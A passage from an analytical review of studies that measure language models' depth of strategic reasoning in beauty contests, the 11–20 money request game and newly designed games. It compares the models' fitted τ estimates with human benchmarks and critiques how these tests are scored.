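| Median | 1.09 (0.83–1.36) | 2.87 (2.65–2.88) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 4.00 (0.00–4.86) | 2.45 (2.39–2.54) | 2.46 (2.46–2.92) | 2.46 (0.00–2.46) |

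Excluding p = 4/3, there are 15 comparisons between a reasoning model and the same company's standard model, covering three companies in five conditions. The reasoning model has the higher τ in 14 of them. The exception is the median condition, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher τ than Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models do not always have a higher τ than other companies' standard models. In the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking has a lower τ than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about the same τ as GPT-4.

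Kader and Lee attribute the gap to the reinforcement learning on step-by-step solutions that developers use to train reasoning models. That is plausible, but the reasoning models are also newer than their standard counterparts. Running Claude Sonnet 4 with its thinking switched off would have separated the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

Claude Sonnet 4's baseline interval runs from 0.00 to 4.23, so at least some of the redrawn samples fit a population of random players better than one with about four steps of reasoning. The interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no width, probably because nearly all of its answers were the same number. Neither interval is much help in predicting how the model would answer a differently worded question. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made little difference to the estimates, though it couldn't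 be changed for o1-preview.

A fall in τ from one condition to another can also mislead. For o1-preview it drops from 4.42 to 2.52 when p goes from 2/3 to 1/2, but in the standard cognitive hierarchy model both values imply an average guess of about 18. The smaller multiplier simply makes each step longer. GPT-4's drop is a real failure. Its values imply that its average rose from about 27 to about 39, although a lower multiplier calls for lower guesses. (These averages are rough, since Kader and Lee's version of the model adds the equilibrium type.)

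A similar gap between the two kinds of model appears in other games. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated τ for 22 models in 13 games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and signaling games. Three reasoning models, o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, led in most games, but smaller models matched or beat them in some. Asking the other models to think step by step helped the weaker ones but sometimes made the stronger ones do worse.

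Experimental settings can easily distort comparisons between standard and reasoning models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier results from a different set of games. They had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and when some reasoning models hit the cap and returned nothing, the software recorded a fixed move as if the model had chosen it. After the correction, they also stopped treating their fitted parameter as a measure of rationality and treated it as a summary of how a given model behaves under given payoffs. τ should be read in the same limited way.

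### The human benchmark

Almost half of Nagel's 67 students guessed close to level 1 or level 2, but the baseline estimate of 0.00 for people, taken literally, means that they all guessed at random. Choosing τ to match their average guess of 36.73, as Camerer and colleagues would have done, gives about 1.1. The likelihood method probably gives zero because the students' guesses were scattered and had several peaks, which a single Poisson distribution fits badly. Kader and Lee give the same explanation for a low estimate in the 11–20 money request game, where people did better than most of the models.

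The estimate of 3.01 for an unspecified number of players comes from the newspaper contests, and it agrees with the 3.0 that Camerer and colleagues found for newspaper readers. The estimate therefore reflects who was playing rather than any effect of leaving out the number of players.

The lead of o1-preview over people ranges from more than four steps in the baseline to less than half a step against the newspaper readers, because the human benchmark is so unstable. Two reasoning models fall behind people in the unspecified condition, mainly because the people in that condition did unusually well.

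Kader and Lee also compared the raw guesses, which avoids the problem. They tested whether a model's guesses were consistently closer to the equilibrium than people's. In the five conditions with p below 1, o1-preview's guesses were consistently closer in four, and those of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in two each. In the other comparisons for these three models, the distributions crossed. Among the standard models, only GPT-4's guesses were consistently closer than people's, and only in the baseline.

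### Two players

A guess of 0 can never lose in the two-player game, so this is the one condition in which deeper reasoning always helps, as Kader and Lee point out. Almost all of o1-preview's answers were at the equilibrium, which gave it an estimated τ of 7.09. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were only 2.33 and 1.86, so two of the three reasoning models usually missed the winning move, as most people do.

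They missed it even though the prompt contained two worked examples in which the lower number won (10 against 20, then 20 against 30). The models had also correctly said to play any number below 20 against an opponent who picks 20.

A player can see that the lower number always wins without a seven-step chain of beliefs. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) makes the general objection that a game cannot reveal strategic depth if a model can reach the right action without iterated reasoning. So although o1-preview handled this version better than the other five models, the result is only weak evidence of how far it can follow another player's thinking.

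### When the numbers have to go up

With p = 4/3, each level guesses higher than the last. Starting from 50, level 1 guesses 66.7 and level 2 guesses 88.9. Level 3 would guess 118.5, but the maximum is 100, so it reaches the equilibrium of 100 in three steps. With p = 2/3, no finite number of steps reaches the equilibrium of 0.

The upward version should be easier on that count, but five of the six models had an estimated τ of 0.00 and o1-preview had 0.95. Kader and Lee suggest that the models have learned to move toward lower numbers because their training texts mostly contain the downward version. The arithmetic was not the obstacle, since the models had found the best reply to a list of guesses in this version too. The prompt's examples also showed 30 and 70 winning.

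A further reason may be that the usual proof for p = 2/3 begins by ruling out every guess above 66.7, whereas with p = 4/3 the target can lie anywhere from 0 to 133, so no guess can be ruled out this way. Kader and Lee describe 100 as the only equilibrium, but with 11 players, everyone choosing 0 is also an equilibrium. If ten players choose 0 and one switches to 10, the average is 0.9, the target is 1.2, and the players who chose 0 still win. A model that simply recalled 0 as the answer would therefore be making an equilibrium choice, but it would lose against people who guess above 50.

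An estimate of 0.00 doesn't show whether the models carried over answers from the familiar version of the game. Any guess far from all of 66.7, the higher steps and 100 counts as random, including a carried-over 0 or 33. Consistent guesses of 0 or 33 would be much stronger evidence for the training-text explanation than a τ of zero is.

People found the upward version hard too. Their τ was 0.36, and Kader and Lee note that Ho, Camerer and Weigelt's 1998 data with p = 1.3 also gave an estimate of zero. People's raw guesses were still closer to 100 than those of every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

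### Guessing games with a different target for each player

Kader and Lee took their second game from Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006). Each of two players tries to guess the other's number times a multiplier. Players have their own multipliers and ranges of permitted numbers, and both know all of these values. The game appears in print much less often than the beauty contest, so its answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

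Suppose player 1 may choose from 100 to 900 and aims for 0.5 times the other's guess, while player 2 may choose from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times the other's guess. Level-0 players average the midpoints of their ranges, 500 and 300. From there:

| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 300 = 150 | 1.5 × 500 = 750, cut to 500 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 500 = 250 | 1.5 × 150 = 225 |
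| 3 | 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 | 1.5 × 250 = 375 |
| 4 | 0.5 × 375 = 187.5 | 1.5 × 112.5 = 168.75 |
| Equilibrium | 100 | 150 |

The guesses alternately rise and fall as they approach the equilibrium, which makes the levels easier to tell apart than in the beauty contest. A player earns 200 − d points plus 100 − d/10 points, where d is the distance between the player's guess and that player's own target. Neither part can fall below zero, and the maximum total is 300.

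Each model played 16 such games in a row without feedback, and the researchers repeated the sequence 100 times. They left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which almost always failed the preliminary questions about best replies. The comparison group was the 88 people in the original experiment.

| Players | τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.84 | 1.78–4.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 1.94 | 1.29–2.91 |
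| People | 1.78 | 0.81–3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.51 | 0.68–2.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.00–1.43 |

The one standard model clearly has the lowest estimated depth, with answers mostly at levels 0 and 1. Among the reasoning models, o1-preview is a step above people and the other two are close to people, with wide overlap throughout. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* summarizes this result by saying that reasoning models take nearly three steps and people take fewer than two, but o1-preview is the only reasoning model that fits this description.

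The lead is larger when measured by equilibrium answers. In 12 of the 16 games, o1-preview chose the equilibrium more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 10 or 11 games (the paper gives both figures), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in four, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three.

Those counts can overstate equilibrium reasoning, because level 1 already reaches the equilibrium in one game and level 2 does in four others. Kader and Lee's estimation assigns such answers to the equilibrium type, so a player who always stops after two steps would appear to play the equilibrium in five of the 16 games. However, o1-preview's lead doesn't come from those games, and it includes a game in which the equilibrium is 11 steps away. A model that reaches the equilibrium in that game has more likely solved for it directly than taken 11 steps one by one.

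### Depth and winnings

Kader and Lee say that reasoning models "outperform" people, meaning that the models' answers are closer to the equilibrium. They acknowledge in a footnote that deeper reasoning does not always lead to a better outcome. In the example above, if player 2 is a level-1 player who guesses 500, a level-2 guess of 250 earns player 1 the full 300 points. The equilibrium guess of 100 misses the target by 150 and earns 135.

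The best depth in the beauty contest also depends on the other players. Against a group like Nagel's students, two steps are about right, and a level-4 guess misses the target by 14 points. Against newspaper readers, where numbers between 13 and 17 won, a third step improves the guess but a fourth doesn't. The baseline estimates of 4.42 for o1-preview and 4.00 for Claude Sonnet 4 therefore suggest that both models would reason too many steps against either group, although Kader and Lee count these as the best performances.

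The prompt probably had a lot to do with these numbers. Kim asked models to maximize their chances of winning, to think step by step and to write out their reasoning before the guess. Four of the models in that experiment are the same as Kader and Lee's or close relatives, and their mean guesses with p = 2/3 were:

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.94 | 5.12 |
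| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.44 | 16.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.94 | 8.30 |
| o1 | 20.32 | 0.00 |

Against humans, the standard models instead guess lower than the reasoning models. By the level-k formula, GPT-4's mean guess corresponds to 3.3 steps and o1's to 2.2. Kim's prompt didn't give the number of players. In Kader and Lee's matching condition, GPT-4 had a τ of only 0.83, which implies an average guess of nearly 40. GPT-4 therefore appears to reason more deeply when prompted to reason and win than when prompted to act like a person.

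In Kim's data, reasoning models adjust their guesses to their opponents more than standard models do. Between human and AI opponents, o1 changed its guess by 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 12, compared with 8 for GPT-4 and 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against people, all six OpenAI reasoning models that Kim tested, up to GPT-5, averaged between 20 and 21.5, close to the best reply to a typical human group. This evidence suggests that longer thinking helps a model decide how many steps of reasoning to use against a given opponent, and that a high τ against human opponents is a poor sign of that ability.

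### Models released since

Huang and colleagues measured win rates against recorded human players for models from as late as July 2026. GPT-4.1, which they describe as the strongest GPT model without reasoning, was one of the two best players, winning 17%. OpenAI's newer reasoning models won less often, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 10% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 11%, not much more than GPT-5.4. With 1,000 test cases, their gap from GPT-4.1 is too large to be chance. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, won 9%.

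Anthropic's models show no such decline. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15% and Opus 5 won 16%, close to the result for Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 12%, slightly less than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash at 14%. More capable models do not reliably win more often here.

The low win rates of the GPT reasoning models would fit overshoot, but a win rate alone doesn't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high. The models also saw the averages of earlier rounds, so part of the task was predicting the next value of a falling average.

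## The 11–20 money request game

A beauty contest guess can fall between two levels, and a model may know the solution from its training text. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a less familiar game in which every answer corresponds to a level. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

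The obvious request is 20, the largest sum available without risk, so 20 is level 0. The best reply to 20 is 19, which earns 39 with the bonus, so 19 is level 1. Each further level requests one less, which makes 18 level 2 and 17 level 3. The chain continues down to 11, but the best reply to 11 is 20, which starts the chain again.

Because the chain loops, if both players settled on any single number, one of them could gain by switching. The Nash equilibrium is therefore mixed: players choose at random with fixed probabilities, and every number they use must earn the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so the two are equal when that chance is 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Nobody asks for 14, which would earn only 19 on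 average.

### What people ask for

Arad and Rubinstein gave the basic game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory, and paid them what they earned. Other students played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive, but *General Social Agents* (2025) explains that the equilibrium stays the same because nobody asks for 11 in it. In the costless version, 20 still pays 20 but every lower number pays 17 before any bonus, so asking for 18 or 17 instead of 19 costs nothing.

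The last column shows what each request would earn on average, in shekels, against the 108 students in the basic game.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium, basic (%) | People, basic (%) | People, cycle (%) | People, costless (%) | Average earnings, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 | 23.0 |
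| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 14.2 |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12.6 |
| 11 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11.0 |

In the basic game, 17 was both the most common request and the most profitable one. The students' written explanations mostly support interpreting requests of 19, 18 and 17 as one, two and three steps of reasoning. They give little support for interpreting lower requests this way. Only one student justified 16 by four steps, none justified a lower number by five or more, and many said they had guessed.

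### Eight models from early 2024

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the basic game 1,000 times each, in separate sessions, between February and April 2024. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time and Claude 3 Opus almost every time, while Claude 3 Sonnet almost always asked for 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception, giving answers at every level, with a mean of 15.5.

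Gao and colleagues concluded that the models typically reason two levels less deeply than people. This would have lowered their earnings against the Tel Aviv students, because 19 earns barely more than the safe 20 and almost 3 shekels less than 17. The gap also depends on which people the models are compared with, since the 143 Americans whose answers the researchers collected online generally showed less depth than the students.

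The study compared whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. The reported figures fit a scale that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. GPT-4 scored 0.50, and the other seven models scored between 0.39 and 0.56. A lack of variety raises the score, as does a lack of depth, so a model that asked for 17 every time would still score about 0.33.

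Some of the models' explanations showed that they had misread the rules. GPT-3.5 justified 12 by saying it would earn 32 if the other player asked for 13, and called this the maximum. That explanation doesn't justify counting the answer as eight steps of reasoning. Both Claude models sometimes expected the bonus for asking for one shekel more than the other player, rather than one less. Claude 3 Opus also defended 20 as fair, although the bonus costs the other player nothing.

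GPT-4 stayed at 19 in both variants, and Claude 3 Opus stayed very close to 19. People moved from 17 and 18 toward 19, so GPT-4's answer matches the most common human answer in two of the three versions. Gao and colleagues criticize GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet for shifting in the costless version, where they say people's choices did not change significantly. But Arad and Rubinstein report that the split among 17, 18 and 19 did change significantly, and both models shifted in the same direction as people, to 19.

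### Changing the prompt, the language and the training

GPT-4 still asked for 19 every time when told that it was a "rational player" or a "human player", but it asked for 20 almost every time when the prompt was in Chinese. GPT-3.5 was less stable, with a mean request of 15.1 in Spanish, 17.5 in Chinese and 18.1 in German. Assigning it either role left its mean near 15.3 but greatly narrowed the spread. When the researchers repeated the English version with the same prompt in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet's request had moved from 20 to 19, a change of one reasoning level.

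They then tried to bring the models closer to people:

- Asking for step-by-step reasoning left GPT-4 at 19. Telling models to take a deep breath did little for the largest ones, though it cut the divergence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.39 to 0.19.
- Three worked answers in the prompt pulled the models toward whatever numbers the examples contained.
- Descriptions of the 143 Americans, including age, income and religion, did not make the answers more varied or more human.
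- Access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper brought GPT-4 down to 0.13, still significantly different from people.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, brought GPT-4o to 0.01, where the test could no longer distinguish it from the students.

The last result shows only that GPT-4o can reproduce a distribution it has been given, because the researchers built the training examples to match the 108 students' choices and then tested the model against those same choices. They caution that the result doesn't show how the model would behave in new situations. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a large collection of human experiments, gave varied answers but still scored 0.20.

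### Reasoning models in the same game

Kader and Lee had each of the six models from their beauty contest play the game 100 times. The table shows the estimated τ, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Players | Basic version | Costless version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) | 1.00 (0.93–1.06) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
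| o1-preview | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) | 1.60 (1.53–1.67) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0.00 (0.00–0.70) | 1.64 (1.57–1.70) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.00 (1.00–1.22) | 1.89 (1.89–1.89) |
| People | 3.14 (2.17–3.65) | 2.45 (1.16–2.45) |

Model generation explains little of the gap between models and people. GPT-4, the only model name common to both studies, takes about one step in each, despite different prompts and probably different versions. The newer o1-preview takes only slightly more in this game, although it led the beauty contest with more than four steps. Reasoning models have a clearer advantage over standard ones in the costless version, but all three still have a lower τ than people.

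A τ of zero or one can correspond to quite different behavior. Kader and Lee's estimation treats any request of 15 or less as random. Claude Sonnet 4 has a τ of zero in the basic version, but its requests were lower overall than people's, so it was not simply taking the safe 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave a separate cluster of deep answers despite its low τ. When Kader and Lee estimated the share of each level directly, Gemini matched or exceeded people in the basic version. In the costless version, most of its answers were at level 1, and its τ nearly doubled.

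The human figure is also uncertain. Arad and Rubinstein estimated an average of 2.36 steps from the same 108 choices. Part of the difference may come from Kader and Lee's formula, which has each player undercut the rounded average of the lower steps' requests. A player gets the bonus only by asking for exactly one less than the opponent, so it is better to undercut a number that many opponents are likely to choose. With τ at 3.14, the formula has a step-3 player ask for 18, which earns about 25 on average against the opponents she expects, but asking for 17 would earn about 28.

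### Why the models looked shallow

Part of the reversal comes from Kader and Lee's human estimate, which rises from 0.00 in the baseline beauty contest to 3.14 in this game. Their estimate for GPT-4 is about one step, much as it was in several versions of the beauty contest. The estimates for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about three steps each, which the rise in the human estimate does not explain.

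Gao and colleagues favor the explanation that models reason less deeply in the 11–20 game because it is less famous than the beauty contest. They asked each model 100 times to state the rules of each game. The models stated the beauty contest's rules correctly in 75 to 100% of attempts but almost never got the 11–20 game's rules right. The best model on the 11–20 game, Claude 3 Sonnet, was correct 2.9% of the time. However, knowing the rules of the beauty contest doesn't prove that a model copied its answer. Fame also cannot explain all of o1-preview's decline, because o1-preview took nearly three steps of reasoning in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-player guessing games, which are also little known.

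In those guessing games, each player has a single equilibrium number, so a model can score highly by calculating and submitting it. The 11–20 game has no such number. A model that worked out the mixed equilibrium would find that every number from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average, so it would have no reason to prefer 17 to 20. This difference between the games fits the fall in o1-preview's estimate better than fame does, although nobody has isolated its effect from those of the other differences.

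The safe payoff probably matters as well. No number in the beauty contest guarantees a payoff, while requesting 20 here guarantees 20 shekels. A cautious player might stay at 20 or give up one shekel for a chance at the bonus. The costless version tests only part of this idea. It removes the extra cost of going below 19, and o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 showed more depth there, but GPT-4 barely changed. It also raises the cost of leaving 20 from one shekel to three, so a cautious player still has a reason to stay at 20.

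Specific differences in prompt wording could have contributed. Gao and colleagues only stated the rules and asked for a number. Kader and Lee kept the role instruction from their beauty contest and added worked examples, including one showing that 20 is the best reply to 11. They included it because some models had answered this case badly, and they note that it makes the instructions essentially those of the cycle version. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiments, 32% of people asked for 17 in the basic version, but only 10% did in the cycle version, which draws attention to 20. Kader and Lee still compared the models with people who had played the basic version, which probably exaggerates the human lead.

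Neither study told the models to maximize their earnings. GPT-4 guessed much lower in beauty contests that included this instruction. The closest prompt in these studies was the "rational player" role, under which GPT-4 still requested 19. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* later tested newer models on the game, but it gave them a description of the opponent's level or a sample of its past choices, so the results don't show how deeply the models reason without that information.

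### People's depth changes between games too

A model that reasons deeply in one game and shallowly in another is behaving as people do. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, compared the same people's levels of reasoning in two families of games and found no correlation. How two people ranked relative to each other in one family also did not predict how they ranked in the other.

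The 116 students at Ohio State University played four undercutting games, in which a player usually wins by choosing exactly one less than the opponent, and six guessing games of the Costa-Gomes and Crawford type. In an earlier version of the paper, Georganas and colleagues report that 27.3% of the students had the same level in both types of game, slightly less than the 29.4% expected if levels had been assigned at random. Levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games. Tests of intelligence, memory and reflection mostly did not predict students' levels.

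They explain this by proposing that different games trigger different ways of deciding, and that level-k reasoning is only one of these. They suspect that long instructions and a test on best replies can trigger level-k reasoning. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used both, and 48.9% of their subjects' guesses matched a level exactly, compared with 14.2% at Ohio State. Kader and Lee also tested their models on best replies, but they asked each question in a separate session, so the test could not have prepared the models for the game, though the worked examples in the prompt could have.

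## Games built so that the answer cannot be recalled

When a language model guesses 22 or 0 in a beauty contest, the guess alone doesn't show whether the model calculated the answer or recalled a published one. Results from other games are mixed. Most models failed when p was 4/3, apparently because they carried over a habit from the usual version. But o1-preview did well in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's little-known guessing games, where it probably had to calculate.

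One remedy is to write new games whose solutions nobody has published. Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar did this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (August 2026) and tested four models on up to ten steps of reasoning. They also state a condition that a game must meet if a player's depth of reasoning is to be identified from a single choice.

### A different action for every depth

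Each depth's action can be listed in order, starting with the level-0 action, where every later action is the best reply to the one before it. The game separates depths 0 through K if the first K + 1 actions on this list are all different. If an action appears twice among them, players at two different depths do the same thing, and no amount of data on their choices can distinguish them.

Zhang and Sarkar illustrate the problem with a simplified version of a bargaining game that other researchers had used to measure models' depth. Two players each claim items from a pool, and both get nothing if they claim more than it holds. Suppose the pool holds five books and three hats, and a level-0 player claims four books and one hat. If every item is worth something, the best reply is to claim what is left, one book and two hats. The best reply to that claim is four books and one hat again. A player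 who thinks two steps ahead therefore makes the same claim as one who doesn't think about the opponent.

The ordinary beauty contest, with p = 2/3 and whole-number guesses, and the original 11–20 game both separate depths of reasoning up to 9. In the beauty contest, the level-k guesses round to 50, 33, 22, 15, 10, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and first repeat at depth 10. The main weakness of both games as tests of language models is that their answers have been published.

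### The Ring 11–20 game

In Zhang and Sarkar's new game, five players sit in a ring. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for picking a number exactly 3 below the left neighbor's. A player gets 3 extra points for picking a number exactly 7 above the right neighbor's. A level-k player expects both neighbors to play at level k − 1.

A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. If both neighbors pick 20, the best reply is 17, which earns 27. The best reply to 17 is 14, and the best reply to 14 is 11. Subtracting 3 again is no longer the best reply, because against two neighbors at 11, picking 8 earns 18, picking 20 earns 20 with no bonus, and picking 18 earns 21 with the smaller bonus. A level-4 player therefore picks 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, after which it returns to 20, so the game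 can distinguish depths up to 9.

The jumps expose a shortcut. A model that works out 20, 17, 14 and 11 and then keeps subtracting 3 will answer 8, 5 or 2, and none of those numbers belongs to any depth. The other three games lack this safeguard. They adapt well-known games with new numbers and payoffs:

| Game | Choices | Payoff | Best replies in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 50 to 70 | The number chosen, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for being exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
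| All-pay auction | Bids of 0 to 10 | A prize of 12 for the higher bidder, or 6 each in a tie; both players pay their bids | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Nash demand game | Demands of 1 to 20 | The full demand if the two add up to 20 or less; otherwise 80% of it for the lower demand and nothing for the other | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |

Each of these sequences moves by a constant step, apart from the last move in the demand game, so a model can find the first reply and multiply the step to get later ones. The new numbers also hide only the printed answer. The training text still contains the idea of undercutting an opponent who is undercutting you, so a good score shows that a model can apply a known method to new payoffs.

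### When the prompt states the opponent's level

The four models were Gemma 4 31B from Google, Qwen 3.6 27B from Alibaba, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the right answer took 1 to 10 steps. Zhang and Sarkar repeated every combination 20 times. They prompted each model to play as a rational game theorist and show its reasoning.

For levels 0 to 3, the prompt described the opponent in ordinary language, for example as a basic strategist who expects a naive opponent. From level 4 upward, it gave the level as a number and stated that a player at each level plays the best reply to the level below. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right and, in parentheses, the percentage that were no more than one level off. It leaves out depth 10 in the ring game, where the right answer is the same as at level 0.

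| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 (99.0) | 54.0 (100.0) | 49.0 (91.0) | 41.1 (97.8) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 (95.5) | 92.5 (100.0) | 83.5 (94.0) | 86.0 (98.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 (96.5) | 87.5 (95.5) | 88.0 (89.5) | 71.1 (80.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 (99.5) | 91.0 (100.0) | 86.5 (89.0) | 86.7 (89.4) |

Qwen and DeepSeek did nearly as well in the ring game as in the other games, so they were not simply extending a constant step. Gemma did somewhat worse in the ring game and tended to fail at depths 9 and 10.

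Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one step short once the required depth passed 4. Zhang and Sarkar examined the chain of numbers it wrote down, such as 70, 68, 66, and found that each number was normally the right reply to the one before, but the chain was too short. These errors began at the same depth where the prompt switched from descriptions to numbered levels, and they acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of the greater depth.

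The figures in parentheses also understate the loss from being one step off. A level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 60. The right reply, 58, earns 82 points with the bonus. A player who stops one step short also asks for 60 and earns 60 points.

Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models can therefore usually follow a chain of up to eight replies, far more than the one to three steps people typically take in guessing and money request games. But the prompt specified the length of the chain, so this depth isn't comparable with an estimate such as Kader and Lee's τ.

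### When the model sees only past moves

In the other half of the experiment, the prompt contained no information about the opponent. The model could call a tool that returned 30 of the opponent's past moves, and it had to use them to predict the opponent's next move.

Zhang and Sarkar added noise to the opponent's moves. The opponent usually picks the best reply for its level but sometimes picks something else, more often when the alternative is nearly as good. A precision parameter, λ, sets how reliably it picks the best reply, and they tested values of 1, 3 and 10. Their pooled totals imply an average accuracy of about 5% at λ = 1 and λ = 3, roughly what random picking would achieve. The table gives the percentage of right answers at λ = 10, where the opponent's level shows most clearly. The last row of the table is not in the paper.

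| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 80.5 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 55.0 |
| Depths at which the "right" answer earns the most | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 9 |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models compute best replies well but are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth from behavior. The scores in the auction and the demand game seem to show a large gap between the two abilities. However, the scoring accepts only the best reply to the opponent's most likely move, while a player facing a noisy opponent should consider all the moves the opponent might make, weighted by their probability.

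In the auction, the sampling rule makes a level-3 opponent bid 3 about 63% of the time, 4 about 23% and 5 about 9%. The answer scored as correct is 4, which earns 5.0 on average. A bid of 5 earns 5.9 because it also beats the opponent's bids of 4. Bidding one higher than the scored answer earns more on average against every opponent from level 1 to level 8. A model that bid this way would almost never match the scored answer exactly but would still be within one level of it, as the four models were in 78 to 90% of auction trials.

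The gap is wider in the demand game. A level-3 opponent demands 17 in fewer than half of cases and usually demands slightly less in the rest. The answer scored as correct, 16, earns about 5.7 on average because it earns nothing when the opponent demands 16 or slightly less. Demanding 13 earns about 9.4 but would be scored as three steps too deep.

The last row of the table extends this calculation to every depth. A player who understood the opponent perfectly and maximized average earnings would score about 80% in the modified 11–20 game, 10% in the auction, close to zero in the demand game and 44% in the ring, though a sample of 30 moves can shift these figures a little. The models' scores follow the same order and are close to these figures except in the ring, where they are higher. There the models seem to have replied to the most common move in some cases where a safe 20 would have earned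 slightly more.

The errors that Zhang and Sarkar highlight also fit this explanation. At depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar treat as falling back to level 0. The opponent asks for 52 about three quarters of the time, so 50, the answer scored as correct, earns 68.3 on average, while 70 always earns 70.

According to the paper, the models reasoned several steps too far at depth 1. But in this half of the experiment the level-0 opponent picked its moves at random, and the scored answer is not the best reply to random moves in any of the four games. In the auction, for example, the best bid against a random opponent is 10, while the scored answer is 1.

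The models' written predictions are better evidence about whether they misjudged the opponent. At λ = 10, these predictions closely matched the opponent's level, including at depths 1 and 10, so the models seem to have judged the opponent's depth fairly well when the record of past moves was reasonably clean. The accuracy scores can't show how well they judge it when the record is noisier. Pechon-Elkins and Chun, who had to correct their own scoring, concluded that in game-based tests it is harder to measure ability validly than to rank models by it.

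Zhang and Sarkar also counted how often a model wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. All four models were more accurate in trials where they wrote this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 40% in those trials and 19% in the others. Zhang and Sarkar say this kind of reasoning improves performance, but their comparison pools clean and noisy histories. A clean history makes it easier both to recognize a strategic opponent and to find the scored answer, so these remarks would be associated with higher accuracy even if they did not improve it.

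### Comparing the stated reasoning with the action

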